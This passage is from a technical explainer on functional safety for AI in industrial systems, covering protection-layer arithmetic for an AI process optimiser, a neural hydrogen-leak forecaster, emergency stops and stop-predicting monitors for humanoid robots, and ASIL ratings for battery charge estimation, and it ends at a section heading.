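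Engineers use a layer of protection analysis to calculate how reliable the shutdown has to be, given the other layers. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each layer fails. In an invented example based on the earlier vessel, a disturbance pushes the pressure past the trip point once a year unless operators intervene. A separate high-pressure alarm lets them deal with nine in ten of these disturbances, which leaves 0.1 demands a year on the trip, or one every ten years. With yearly tests, the trip has a PFDavg of 0.0044, so the vessel exceeds its design limit 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 times a year. If the company tolerates 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years, the plant meets its target at less than half the tolerated frequency.

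The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes separate control and shutdown systems as the preferred arrangement under IEC 61508. An AI optimiser belongs on the control side, where it reads measurements and sends set points to the controller. It should have no access to the logic solver.

The separation has to include the computer network. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If an AI needs live readings from the shutdown system's sensors, the company has a reason to connect the AI's network to the shutdown system's. A one-way link that sends readings out and blocks incoming commands solves most of this problem.

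### Sequenced shutdown

Closing the inlet and stopping the pump is enough for the invented vessel. But in many plants an abrupt stop is itself dangerous, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Perez calls the alternative a sequenced shutdown, in which operators and automatic systems shut the plant down in a set order.

When a reactor combines two chemicals that give off heat as they react, the feed has to stop first during an emergency shutdown, while the cooling pump and stirrer keep running until the material already inside has reacted. Cutting the power to everything at once stops the cooling while the reactor is still full. The temperature then rises, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, and the vessel may burst or vent toxic gas.

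For this reason, US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California went further and required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An advisory AI would have roughly the employee's role, since it can recommend a shutdown but the operator decides.

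A sequenced shutdown is harder to reuse than a simple one. Engineers designed the sequence for a certain range of starting conditions, and an optimiser may run the reactor hotter, or with more unreacted material in it, than that range allows. The sequence may also depend on ordinary control equipment. For example, the shutdown system may close the feed valve but rely on the normal controller to hold the cooling water at full flow. An optimiser that throttles the cooling water to save energy can then undo the safe state, even after every part of the trip has worked. The shutdown system must therefore also control the cooling valve, or lock the optimiser out as soon as a trip begins.

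### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, by researchers in Norway, describes a detailed design for an AI that runs alongside a conventional emergency shutdown. The design is for bunkering, the transfer of compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship's tank. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4% to 75%. When the sensors in the tank room measure 4% hydrogen, the emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps.

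That shutdown is expensive and disruptive, and the sensors can't warn of it in advance because they measure only the current concentration. A fluid-dynamics simulation could predict where the gas will go, but it takes hours. The researchers wanted a forecast within seconds, so that operators could slow the transfer or turn on ventilation before the gas reached 4%.

The system starts when any of 29 sensors reads above 0.9% hydrogen. Over the next ten seconds, seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the readings and from features such as how many sensors the hydrogen has reached and how fast the highest reading is climbing. The system averages the seven estimates and, after ten seconds, fixes that value for the rest of the leak. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches a range to each prediction, then uses the leak rate, time and position to forecast the concentration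 anywhere in the room, including places without a sensor. If the forecast approaches 4%, the display recommends preventive action, which the operator has to start by hand.

The data came from 22 real releases and 10 simulated ones in a channel 5.8 metres long. The researchers present the result as a proof of concept and concede that the trained model could not transfer directly to a ship's tank room.

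The leak-rate estimates were off by an average of 0.052 grams a second, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams a second. The forecast concentration was off by an average of 1.76 percentage points when the true leak rate was used as input. The researchers quote this figure in the abstract and compare it with the sensors' own accuracy of 1 point. However, the true rate is unknown during an actual leak, and the average error with the estimated rate was 2.49 points.

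It is more useful to compare the error with the 4% limit. If the display forecasts 2% and that forecast is too low by the average error, the real concentration is about 4.5% and the mixture can burn. The readings in the test set also averaged 10%, far above the level at which the shutdown would have tripped. The forecast has to be accurate below 4% to be useful as an early warning, and an average error dominated by higher concentrations is weak evidence of accuracy in that range.

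The uncertainty ranges were wider than intended. Ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 99.0% of the time, and those meant to contain it half the time did so 88.3% of the time. The researchers chose this version over one whose narrower ranges often missed the real concentration in larger leaks. Ranges that are too wide are safer than ranges that are too narrow, but the 95% ranges averaged 12.8 percentage points in width, more than three times the flammability limit. An operator who followed the researchers' advice to act when the uncertainty is high would therefore act on almost every leak, and would hardly need the forecast. The check also used 14,694 readings from only four releases, and readings from the same release resemble one another.

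The training data contained few leaks above 1.0 gram a second, and the networks severely underestimated them. A low estimate of the leak rate produces a low forecast, so the display understates the danger most when the leak is biggest. The researchers want manual supervision above 1.0 gram a second, but the operator would have to use the same low estimate to tell when a leak had passed that rate. Disagreement among the seven networks may give a warning, but all seven were trained on the same sparse data and can produce the same wrong estimate.

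The forecast also does not reflect anything the operator does in response, so even after an intervention it shows what would happen without one. The model has no input for ventilation, and it keeps the leak rate fixed even if the operator slows the transfer and the leak shrinks.

### Level C or level D

There are good arguments for putting the system at usage level D. The emergency shutdown meets its SIL without the AI and trips at 4% whatever the display shows. The AI receives copies of the sensor readings and sends nothing back, which is enough to preserve the shutdown's PFDavg.

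But separate equipment is not enough for level D. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, the example for level C covers AI that raises or lowers the demand rate. Wrong forecasts on the hydrogen display could raise the rate, and the display is meant to lower it by helping operators act early and avoid the shutdown. If the display works as intended, lowering the rate is enough to put it at level C. A note in TR 5469 also places at level C any AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable, which describes the hydrogen display rather well.

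TR 5469 leaves the researchers some choice. Its passage on human supervision assigns tools that help a supervisor foresee the outcome of a decision to "C or D", without explaining how to choose. The same passage warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who takes over from an automated car because the car seems too slow, unaware of black ice on the road.

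One way to choose between levels C and D is to ask whether operators would behave differently without the display. If so, the display affects the demand rate and belongs at level C. Otherwise it belongs at level D, and the plant has no reason to buy it.

Level D also requires control of the AI's behaviour. In the hydrogen design, an input guard and a monitor would provide this control. The guard would check for missing values, wrong formats and signals that have stopped changing, and the monitor would look for data unlike the training set. The researchers list both as still needing implementation, so this part of the level D claim still depends on planned components.

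Moving to level C would rule out learning in service, which matters little for this project because the researchers left updating out of scope. The greater burden would be testing the display with operators to show that it does not raise the number of demands. Even with the right level, a company would not know how dangerous the installation is. Usage levels rank the AI's possible influence on the safety function and do not account for the actual risk from the whole system, as KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, points out in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, its paper on the draft of TR 5469.

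### An optimiser that raises the demand rate

The demand rate matters more when the AI runs the process. A good optimiser makes the pressure steadier, which by itself would reduce demands. But companies usually buy one to increase output, and a steadier process lets them run closer to the limit.

Suppose the optimiser in the invented plant raises the vessel's normal pressure from 8 bar to 9. The trip is unchanged and still acts at 10 bar, so a disturbance that adds 1.2 bar, which used to be harmless, is now large enough to reach the trip point. Assume that disturbances large enough to do so now occur five times a year instead of once, though a real plant would have to measure this. The operators still deal with nine in ten, which leaves 0.5 demands on the trip a year. The vessel now exceeds its design limit 0.5 × 0.0044 = 0.0022 times a year, more than twice what the company tolerates.

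A review of the paperwork can easily miss this. The plant needed a PFDavg of no more than 0.01 before the change and needs 0.002 afterwards. Both are within the range for SIL 2, so an engineer who only checks that the plant has a SIL 2 trip will find nothing wrong. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018) lists, among the second edition's changes, a requirement that any change to the safety system meet IEC 61511. Adding an optimiser doesn't change the safety system, so the problem has to be caught through the plant's general procedure for approving process changes, and someone has to think to ask about demands on the trip.

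With more frequent testing, the plant would meet its target again. If technicians test the trip every four months (2,920 hours), PFDavg falls to 0.000001 × 2,920 / 2, or about 0.0015, and the accident rate falls to about 0.0007 a year.

This assumes that testing never leaves the vessel unprotected. If technicians have to bypass the trip for four hours each time while the plant keeps running, the vessel is unprotected for 12 hours a year. That adds 0.0014 to the probability that the trip is unavailable, and the accident rate goes back up to about 0.0014 a year. Each test would have to take less than about an hour and a half, or the plant would have to stop for it. Alternatively, the company could test yearly and cap the optimiser's operating pressure to limit demands to one every 4.4 years, giving up some of the extra output.

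Operators are supposed to compare actual demands with the number in the analysis, but demands are too rare for this to work quickly. At an average of one demand every two years, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first two years. Alarms are more informative because they are ten times as frequent in this example. If the old analysis predicts one alarm a year and is still right, the chance of recording five or more in a year is about 1 in 270.

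### Above one demand a year

When demands occur more than about once a year, multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg overestimates the accident rate, because the first demand after a hidden failure both causes an accident and reveals the fault.

If D is the number of demands a year, T the time between tests in years and λ the rate of undetected dangerous failures per year, and demands arrive at random, the accident rate is

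λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one demand arrives between a failure and the next test. When DT is small it is close to DT/2, which gives the familiar product. When DT is large it approaches 1, and the accident rate approaches λ. For the invented trip with yearly tests, λ is 0.0088 a year:

| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFDavg | Full formula |
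|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00042 |
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.0070 |
| 12 | 0.053 | 0.0080 |

With monthly demands, the simple product is more than six times the true rate. The true rate is still eight times the company's target, and testing no longer helps much, because a demand will usually expose the fault before a test does. Testing every four months would only reduce the rate from 0.0080 to 0.0066. To meet the target at any demand rate, the trip would need a dangerous failure rate of about one in 9 million hours, compared with one in a million now. If an optimiser pushes the plant into this range, the old trip is no longer adequate, and the company has to buy a better one or run the process further from its limits.

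### One transmitter for the optimiser and the trip

Sharing a pressure transmitter between the optimiser and the trip can be more harmful than a higher demand rate, because a single falsely low reading makes the optimiser raise the pressure and also stops the trip from acting.

Suppose a fifth of the trip's undetected dangerous failures, or 0.2 per million hours, are cases of the transmitter reading low. With separate sensors, such a failure causes an accident only if an unrelated disturbance occurs before the next test. With a shared sensor, the optimiser causes the disturbance itself. If it does so every time and nothing else intervenes, these failures alone cause 0.0018 accidents a year, nearly twice the target. More frequent testing barely reduces the figure if the optimiser reaches the limit within days of the fault.

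The hydrogen design shares its sensors in this way, though the consequences are milder because its AI cannot change the process. If a sensor reads low, the display and the shutdown system both use a reading that understates the leak, and the operator has no independent reading to check it against. The input guard would catch a signal that has gone flat but could miss one that drifts slowly. The simple remedy is to give the optimiser its own transmitter, which also lets the plant compare the two readings and raise an alarm when they differ.

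### Faster upsets

The trip's 7.5-second response is fast enough for a pressure that rises by 0.1 bar a second. Raising the normal pressure to 9 bar doesn't affect this, because the response time is measured from when the pressure reaches the trip point.

If the optimiser increases the flow by running the feed pump harder, and the worst upset then raises the pressure by 0.2 bar a second, the pressure peaks at 11.5 bar. The shutdown uses 7.5 of the 10 seconds available, while the usual rule of thumb allows only half. Above about 0.27 bar a second, the pressure exceeds the vessel's limit before the valve closes. The trip then fails on every such upset even when all its parts work, and PFDavg stays at 0.0044 because it covers only broken equipment. The engineers who approve the optimiser therefore have to set a maximum rate of change as well as a maximum pressure, and enforce both outside the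 AI.

### Operators who rely on the advice

In the hypothetical plant, operators deal with nine out of ten disturbances before the trip has to act. That makes them a layer of protection with a failure probability of 0.1, which an AI adviser can raise or lower.

Operators can misread alarms even without AI. In 2014, four workers died when a DuPont plant at La Porte, Texas, released methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas. High-pressure alarms had sounded, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the vent pipes, according to Perez's account of the official investigation. A forecast that correctly showed a serious release might have corrected them, but one that wrongly showed a minor release would have supported their explanation.

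The hydrogen model is prone to this second kind of error. It does well on leaks below 0.7 grams a second, which made up most of the data, and badly on the largest ones. If leaks in service follow the same pattern, operators will see many roughly correct forecasts before one that badly understates a leak, and by then they will have good reason to trust the model. The study tested the model against recorded leaks, without operators, so it cannot show how much they would trust it.

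If operators at the invented plant wait for the advice and deal with only seven disturbances in ten, the five disturbances a year produce 1.5 demands on the trip instead of 0.5. The plant is then above one demand a year. Testing every four months had brought the plant back to its target, but even with those tests the full formula now gives about 0.0019 accidents a year, nearly twice the target.

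## The emergency stop of a humanoid robot

In the process plant, the AI can stay outside the shutdown system. That separation is much harder in a walking robot, because the same software has to keep it upright both while it works and while it stops. If the software fails, the robot falls. Cutting the power, which puts most machines in a safe state, also makes the robot fall.

### Stop categories and performance levels

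IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the motors, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine and removes their power once it is still. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to slow the machine but leaves their power on afterwards.

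The red button triggers an emergency stop. Under ISO 13850, this stop has to be category 0 or category 1, so it ends with the power off, and the machine may not restart until somebody resets it. The standard treats the button as a supplement to other protection, since a person has to notice the danger and reach the button. The main protection is usually a guard or a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when anybody crosses it.

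Power-off is a good safe state because few components have to work to reach it. A contactor, a heavy-duty switch held closed by an electromagnet, opens when its control current stops, and springs then apply the brakes. A fixed robot arm in this state is fail-passive, like the vessel with its inlet shut.

ISO 13849-1 rates how reliably such a stop must work, in performance levels from a to e. Level d corresponds roughly to SIL 2 and level e to SIL 3. Engineers determine the level from the amount of redundancy, the mean time before each channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and the precautions against common cause failures.

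Cutting the power to a walking robot is itself dangerous. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem either. A report on future humanoid standards by IEEE (2025), the professional body for electrical engineers, notes that engineers have to assume a locked pose is unstable. The safe state is therefore a balanced standstill that a working controller has to actively maintain. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "fail-passive gap" for the difference between this state and the one the machinery standards assume.

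*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes connecting an early version of its warehouse humanoid, Digit, to an external safety controller. When the connection failed, the robot fell, so the safety equipment had introduced a new hazard. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the onboard controller's safety functions meet performance level d. A controller at that level can reliably trigger a stop, but the balancing software determines whether Digit is still upright when the power goes off.

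### A conventional safety chain with a humanoid at the end

Ding and colleagues, four engineers at Siemens, built a work cell to find out how much of the usual safety chain still applies. Their robot, a small humanoid called the G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, carried one-inch cubes between two stations beside a conveyor. The workspace measured about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

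The engineers used certified parts wherever they could buy them, so that only the robot's own parts could lack a reliability figure. They divided the safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain or emergency stop button detects the need to stop. A safety PLC (an industrial computer built for safety functions) evaluates the signal and sends a stop message by radio. The robot reacts by coming to a balanced standstill, and it may not move again until an operator acknowledges the stop.

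For comparison, the study gives figures from a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop, in which two contactors cut the power. ISO 13849-1 and a parallel standard, IEC 62061, calculate the dangerous failures per hour (PFH) somewhat differently:

| Part of the chain | PFH, ISO 13849-1 | PFH, IEC 62061 | In the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified curtain and button |
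| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified safety PLC |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, onboard computer and balancing policy; no established rate |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ | None |

The first total amounts to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours. Both totals meet performance level e and SIL 3, the highest ratings for machinery. The two methods' results for the same pair of contactors differ by a factor of five, so these figures are approximate. They also apply to the components in the example, and Ding and colleagues have not yet recalculated them for their own cell.

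In the humanoid cell, the balancing policy takes the place of the contactors. This is the proprietary software that decides how the robot moves its joints to stay upright, and nobody has established how often it fails. The failure rates in the chain add up, so the least reliable part largely determines the total. If the policy failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the total would be 10⁻⁴ per hour, nearly 14,000 times the reference figure, and a better light curtain would not noticeably reduce it. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence requires 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous operation by a single robot.

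If the policy is a trained neural network, it also falls under usage level A1 in ISO/IEC TR 5469, at the opposite end of the scale from an AI that designers have separated from the shutdown.

The radio message arrives at a software controller on the robot's ordinary Linux computer, which has no safety rating. The engineers chose this arrangement to give the stop command a standard industrial interface alongside the balancing policy. But one crash could disable both the program that receives the command and the program that carries it out. The conventional chain doesn't have this weakness, because its contactor opens if it loses its control signal.

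Ding and colleagues do not rate the robot's reaction or the complete system, and they leave an onboard laser-scanner stop out of the safety argument because they have not established its reliability. They say the controlled halt "tentatively" resembles category 1. But if the power stays on to hold the robot upright, the halt fits the definition of category 2, which ISO 13850 does not accept for an emergency stop.

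### Twelve communication failures

The robot has to stop by itself if it loses contact with the safety PLC. A watchdog timer triggers a standstill when no valid message has arrived for 192 milliseconds. To test this, the engineers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection and stopped the PLC, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

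This result is useful because lost communication made the earlier Digit fall. It shows that the watchdog works and that the robot can stop while moving without toppling. It is much weaker evidence of how often the robot would fail. If the robot falls in a fraction p of stops, the chance of seeing no falls in twelve independent trials is (1 − p)¹². Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.22, so at 95% confidence the trials rule out only fall rates above about one in five. Showing that the robot falls in fewer than one stop in 100 would take about 300 trials without a fall.

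More trials of the same kind would still leave out the worst faults, because all four methods cut communication while the robot's computer, joints and balance sensors kept working. A frozen computer or a motor at its limit would test the balancing policy itself. Ding and colleagues list such failures as a separate hazard, with no failure rate and no governing standard.

The timing was also slightly worse than planned. According to the study, the results match the watchdog limit plus the 0.3 to 1.0 seconds the robot needs to stop. Together these come to at most 1.19 seconds, but the slowest trial took 1.3 seconds. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters in a demonstration, but how far people must stay from the robot depends on the worst case.

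### How far away people have to stay

ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it:

S = K × T + C

K is a fixed approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for a person walking. T is the total time from when someone crosses the curtain to when the dangerous movement stops. C allows for how far somebody can reach through before the curtain reacts, and equals 8 × (d − 14) mm for a curtain that detects objects d millimetres wide. If d is 30, C is 128 mm.

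The worst-case times in the study add up as follows:

| Stage | With observed radio delay (ms) | With watchdog limit (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 | 11 |
| Input module | 10 | 10 |
| Safety PLC cycle | 40 | 40 |
| Radio link | 39 | 192 |
| Reception on the robot | 20 | 20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,120 | 1,273 |

Ding and colleagues use the longest radio delay they observed to calculate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which makes S 1.76 m before adding C. But the system can go up to 192 ms without a radio signal before it reacts, and they describe this limit as the bound on the radio link. Using the limit instead gives about 1.27 seconds, which makes S 2.0 m before adding C.

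Either distance is large for a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m. If the curtain hung along a 3 m side, the robot would always be within 1.5 m of it, which is too close. Along a 1.5 m side, the robot could use only the far 1.24 m of the cell, or 1 m with the longer response time. Otherwise, the curtain has to stand some distance outside the cell, which takes up more factory floor.

Faster electronics would help very little, because halving every delay in the first column except the robot's stopping time would save only 60 ms, or about 10 cm. Nobody can certify the stopping time, which is the longest delay, so even this routine calculation depends on the balancing policy.

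The formula assumes the hazard stays still, but the robot may be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 m/s it covers more than half a metre in 1.1 seconds, so the engineers restrict its speed and the points it may walk to. The robot may also fall. If it is 1.3 m tall, about the height of a G1, it can hit somebody roughly 1.3 m from its feet. If the analysis has to allow for a fall during the stop, the required distance increases from 1.76 m to about 3.1 m, which is more than the length of the cell.

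### Stopping in the middle of a step

A humanoid robot with both feet on the floor has a fairly large area of support and can slow down quickly. During a step it stands on one foot while its body moves towards where the other foot will land. If it freezes then, it tips over, so it has to complete the step first. The shortest possible stopping time therefore depends on when in its stride the stop command arrives.

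Robot engineers describe this with the capture point, the place where the robot must put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, the capture point lies ahead of the centre of mass by

x = v × √(h / g)

where v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, x is 13 cm at 0.5 m/s and 8 cm at 0.3 m/s. If the standing foot extends 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the slower robot can stop on that foot and the faster one needs another step. A speed limit therefore makes the robot easier to stop as well as reducing how far it travels.

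Stopping too hard can also make the robot fall, because a sudden halt pushes its body forward over its feet. The vessel's designers only had to make the valve close fast enough, but the robot's designers have to make it stop before it reaches somebody, without stopping so abruptly that it falls.

Spurious stops are therefore worse here than in the process plant, where they mainly cost money. If one stop in 1,000 ended in a fall and radio interference stopped each robot five times a day, a single robot would fall about every 200 days, and a fleet of 50 would have a fall about every four days. Shortening the watchdog limit from 192 ms to 100 ms would reduce the separation distance by 15 cm, but it would also make spurious stops more common. Ding and colleagues leave the rate of spurious stops to a later study.

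### Predicting whether a stop will work

Since the outcome depends on what the robot is doing at the time, a monitor could keep checking whether a stop would succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this on a G1. (Three of the four Siemens engineers also worked on that project.) The network estimates

V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches a stable standing pose in time, without failing on the way | the stop starts in state x)

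Falls, forbidden collisions and joints pushed past their limits count as failures. The "safe-stoppable envelope" is the set of states in which V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. The monitor is meant to trigger a stop before the robot leaves the envelope.

To get training data, Sun and colleagues recorded the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down. They replayed the recorded states in a simulator, started an emergency stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. Later rounds focused on the states the network had rated worst, which reduced the number of simulations needed.

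According to the simulator, about 35% of the states sampled from the real robot's task were unsafe, so pressing the button at a random moment would be unsafe roughly one time in three. Steady walking was fairly safe, and the risk peaked while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The typical failure was a collision rather than a fall. The stop moves the arms to a fixed pose regardless of what is around them, so they can hit something while the feet stay still. The twelve Siemens trials are not evidence against this, because a balanced standstill counted as a success in those trials.

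On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones. At these rates, if 350 of 1,000 states were unsafe, it would miss about 21 unsafe states and raise about 195 false alarms. The correct answers again came from simulated stops, so the test measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator and is weaker evidence of what the physical robot would do.

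Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2 because, at their most cautious setting, it identified more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. At that setting it also rejected 38% of the safe ones. But a SIL applies to the whole safety function, and a network's accuracy on simulated states does not measure the reliability of the computer or the motors. Even by their reasoning, 94.1% on the real recordings would correspond to a failure probability of 0.059, which is in the SIL 1 band.

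The monitor's accuracy also depends on floor friction. When the simulated floor had more grip than the monitor had been trained for, the share of unsafe states it identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped over the edges of its feet when it braked. An ordinary safety manual could list a range of floor friction as an assumption of use, but the factory would have to keep measuring the friction of its floor.

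A working monitor would keep the robot out of states in which it can't stop safely, so the robot couldn't do its job if picking up an object took it through those states. Sun and colleagues suggest a second recovery policy that first brings the robot back to a state in which it can stop safely, for example by withdrawing its arm. The separation distance would have to allow for the time this takes.

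### What the robot standards cover

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, does not settle any of this. Its first part treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" that somebody else will build into an installation (ISO, 2025). According to the proposal for a new standard published by BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance. ISO 10218 lets robots work near people if they slow down or stop as somebody approaches, but Ding and colleagues note that these methods assume that engineers already know how the robot will stop and that it stays safe once it has stopped.

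IEEE found only one robot safety standard whose scope does not exclude balancing machines, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. This standard requires stable travel but covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out. In 2026, ANSI reaffirmed the text (ANSI, 2020) without technical changes. ISO 18646-5 (ISO, 2026) describes test methods for how well legged robots walk, but states that they are not intended for checking safety requirements.

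ISO is drafting the missing standard as ISO 25785-1. The draft scope on ISO's site covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It includes robots with legs or wheels, but only those used where the public has no general access. A planned second part will cover their integration into workplaces. In mid-2026 the first part was a committee draft under consultation, with further drafts and votes to come.

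Work on the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots officially began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, according to *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, ZDNet Korea's report on a talk by Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3. Franklin said the standard must consider the hazard of robots falling after they lose power, and gave May 2028 as the target for publication. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports that robot makers are closely involved and that the project leader, Kevin Reese, comes from Agility.

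### Cages, soft falls and wheels

Companies that don't want to wait for the standard can keep people away from the robot. Agility says every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. If a locked gate opens only once the robot is switched off and at rest, cutting the power is acceptable again, because a fall may damage the robot but can't hit anybody. Most of the old shutdown analysis then applies, including the contactors and their failure rate. But a humanoid in a cage can't share the aisles and workstations that justify its human shape.

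Agility wants to remove the barriers with Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller can make the robot move around people, stop or sit down. Early access is due in the first half of 2027. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 m in a fall, it would release as much energy as a 10 kg box dropped from about 10 m.

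Sitting down could turn an active safe state into a passive one. A robot resting securely on the floor can lose power without falling, whereas a standing robot needs its battery to stay balanced for as long as anybody is nearby. (Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a charge.) Sitting down and then cutting power resembles a category 1 stop, but the robot still has to stay balanced on the way down and needs a clear place to sit. It also has to detect people in time. Agility plans to run its person-detection software on an Nvidia computing platform, so AI may be part of the trigger as well as the response.

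Another option is to accept that the robot may fall and make the fall less dangerous. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics says it designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to recover its balance after a fault and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself like an imploding building. This would reduce the area the robot can hit, but it could still fall on somebody standing very close, and the founder gives no test results.

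IEEE proposes a scale for the emergency-stop behaviour of humanoid robots. Level 0 cuts the power, level 1 applies brakes, and at level 2 the robot curls up regardless of what is around it. At level 3 it looks at its surroundings and plans a safe way down, and one variant keeps enough power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails. A level 4 robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would miss anybody nearby. The scale ranks capability, and a higher level isn't necessarily more reliable. Level 3 depends on cameras, planning and motors working just after something has failed. Because a level 4 robot plans beforehand, it would still fall clear of people if everything stopped, provided nobody had walked into the place where it would land.

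Designers can also avoid the problem by giving the robot a base that stands without power. Dexmate, an American company, puts long arms on a wheeled base and places the battery and electronics low down. Its co-founder told the same newspaper report that the robot "will not fall". That is too strong, because a machine that is stable at rest can still tip when it brakes. If its centre of mass is at height h and lies a distance b behind the front edge of its support, it stays on its wheels only while the deceleration a satisfies

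a < g × b / h

With b at 0.25 m and h at 0.5 m, the limit is 4.9 m/s². Raising a heavy load until the centre of mass is 1 m high halves the limit to about 2.5 m/s², but engineers can calculate this in advance and set the brakes to stay below it. Once such a robot has stopped on a level floor, it stays upright with the power off, so its designers can keep the contactors and their shutdown analysis.

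## A neural network in a car's battery system

An electric car's battery is easier to shut down than a walking robot. Contactors connect the battery to the motor and the charger, and they open when their control current stops, as they do in a factory emergency stop. Knowing when to open them is harder. That decision depends heavily on the state of charge, the percentage of the battery's capacity that is still available. No sensor measures this directly, so the car has to estimate it, and researchers have tried using a neural network to do so.

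### From a battery function to an ASIL

ISO 26262 begins with an item definition, which states what a vehicle-level function does, where its boundaries are and how it interacts with the rest of the car. *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (2018), a report from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives a worked example for batteries. In work done between 2012 and 2014, Brewer, Nasser and colleagues divided a generic battery system into 27 functions, including charging, cooling and estimating the state of charge. They then asked what happens if a function is missing, delivers too much or too little, works intermittently or sticks at one value.

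If the estimate of the battery's charge is too low, charging continues after the battery is full and the cells can overheat. The main analysis assigns no hazard to an estimate that is too high. But a second analysis in the same report finds that recharging a battery after draining it too far can also overheat the cells, and an estimate that is too high could let the battery drain that far.

The hazard analysis then scores each dangerous situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of 36 combinations that turns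 these scores into an ASIL. Adding the three numbers gives the same results as the table. A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), which means the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

These are some of NHTSA's ratings:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge underestimated, car charging unattended in a garage with a fire alarm | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
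| The same without a fire alarm | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Charge underestimated while the motor brakes the car at high speed and recharges the battery | S2 | E2 | C3 | A |
| Contactors open by mistake at high speed in heavy traffic | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |

The worst situation sets the rating, so preventing an underestimate from overheating the battery is an ASIL C requirement. A fire alarm would lower the rating to B, but a carmaker can't count on every customer having one. The A rating for braking depends on regeneration taking up less than 1% of driving time, which is hard to believe for a modern electric car that slows down mainly with its motor. If regeneration were put in the highest exposure class, E4, the braking situation would also be rated C.

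Other analysts score the same dangers differently. *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) gives sample goals of ASIL D for preventing fire, D for toxic gases, C for overcharging and B for over-discharging. NHTSA assumes that gas venting from the cells injures nobody and gives it no ASIL at all. Anyone who reuses a battery's hazard analysis therefore has to check the severity scores as well as the technology. (ISO published its own guidance on applying ISO 26262 to vehicle batteries, ISO/TR 9968, in 2023.)

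### Half a second to open the contactors

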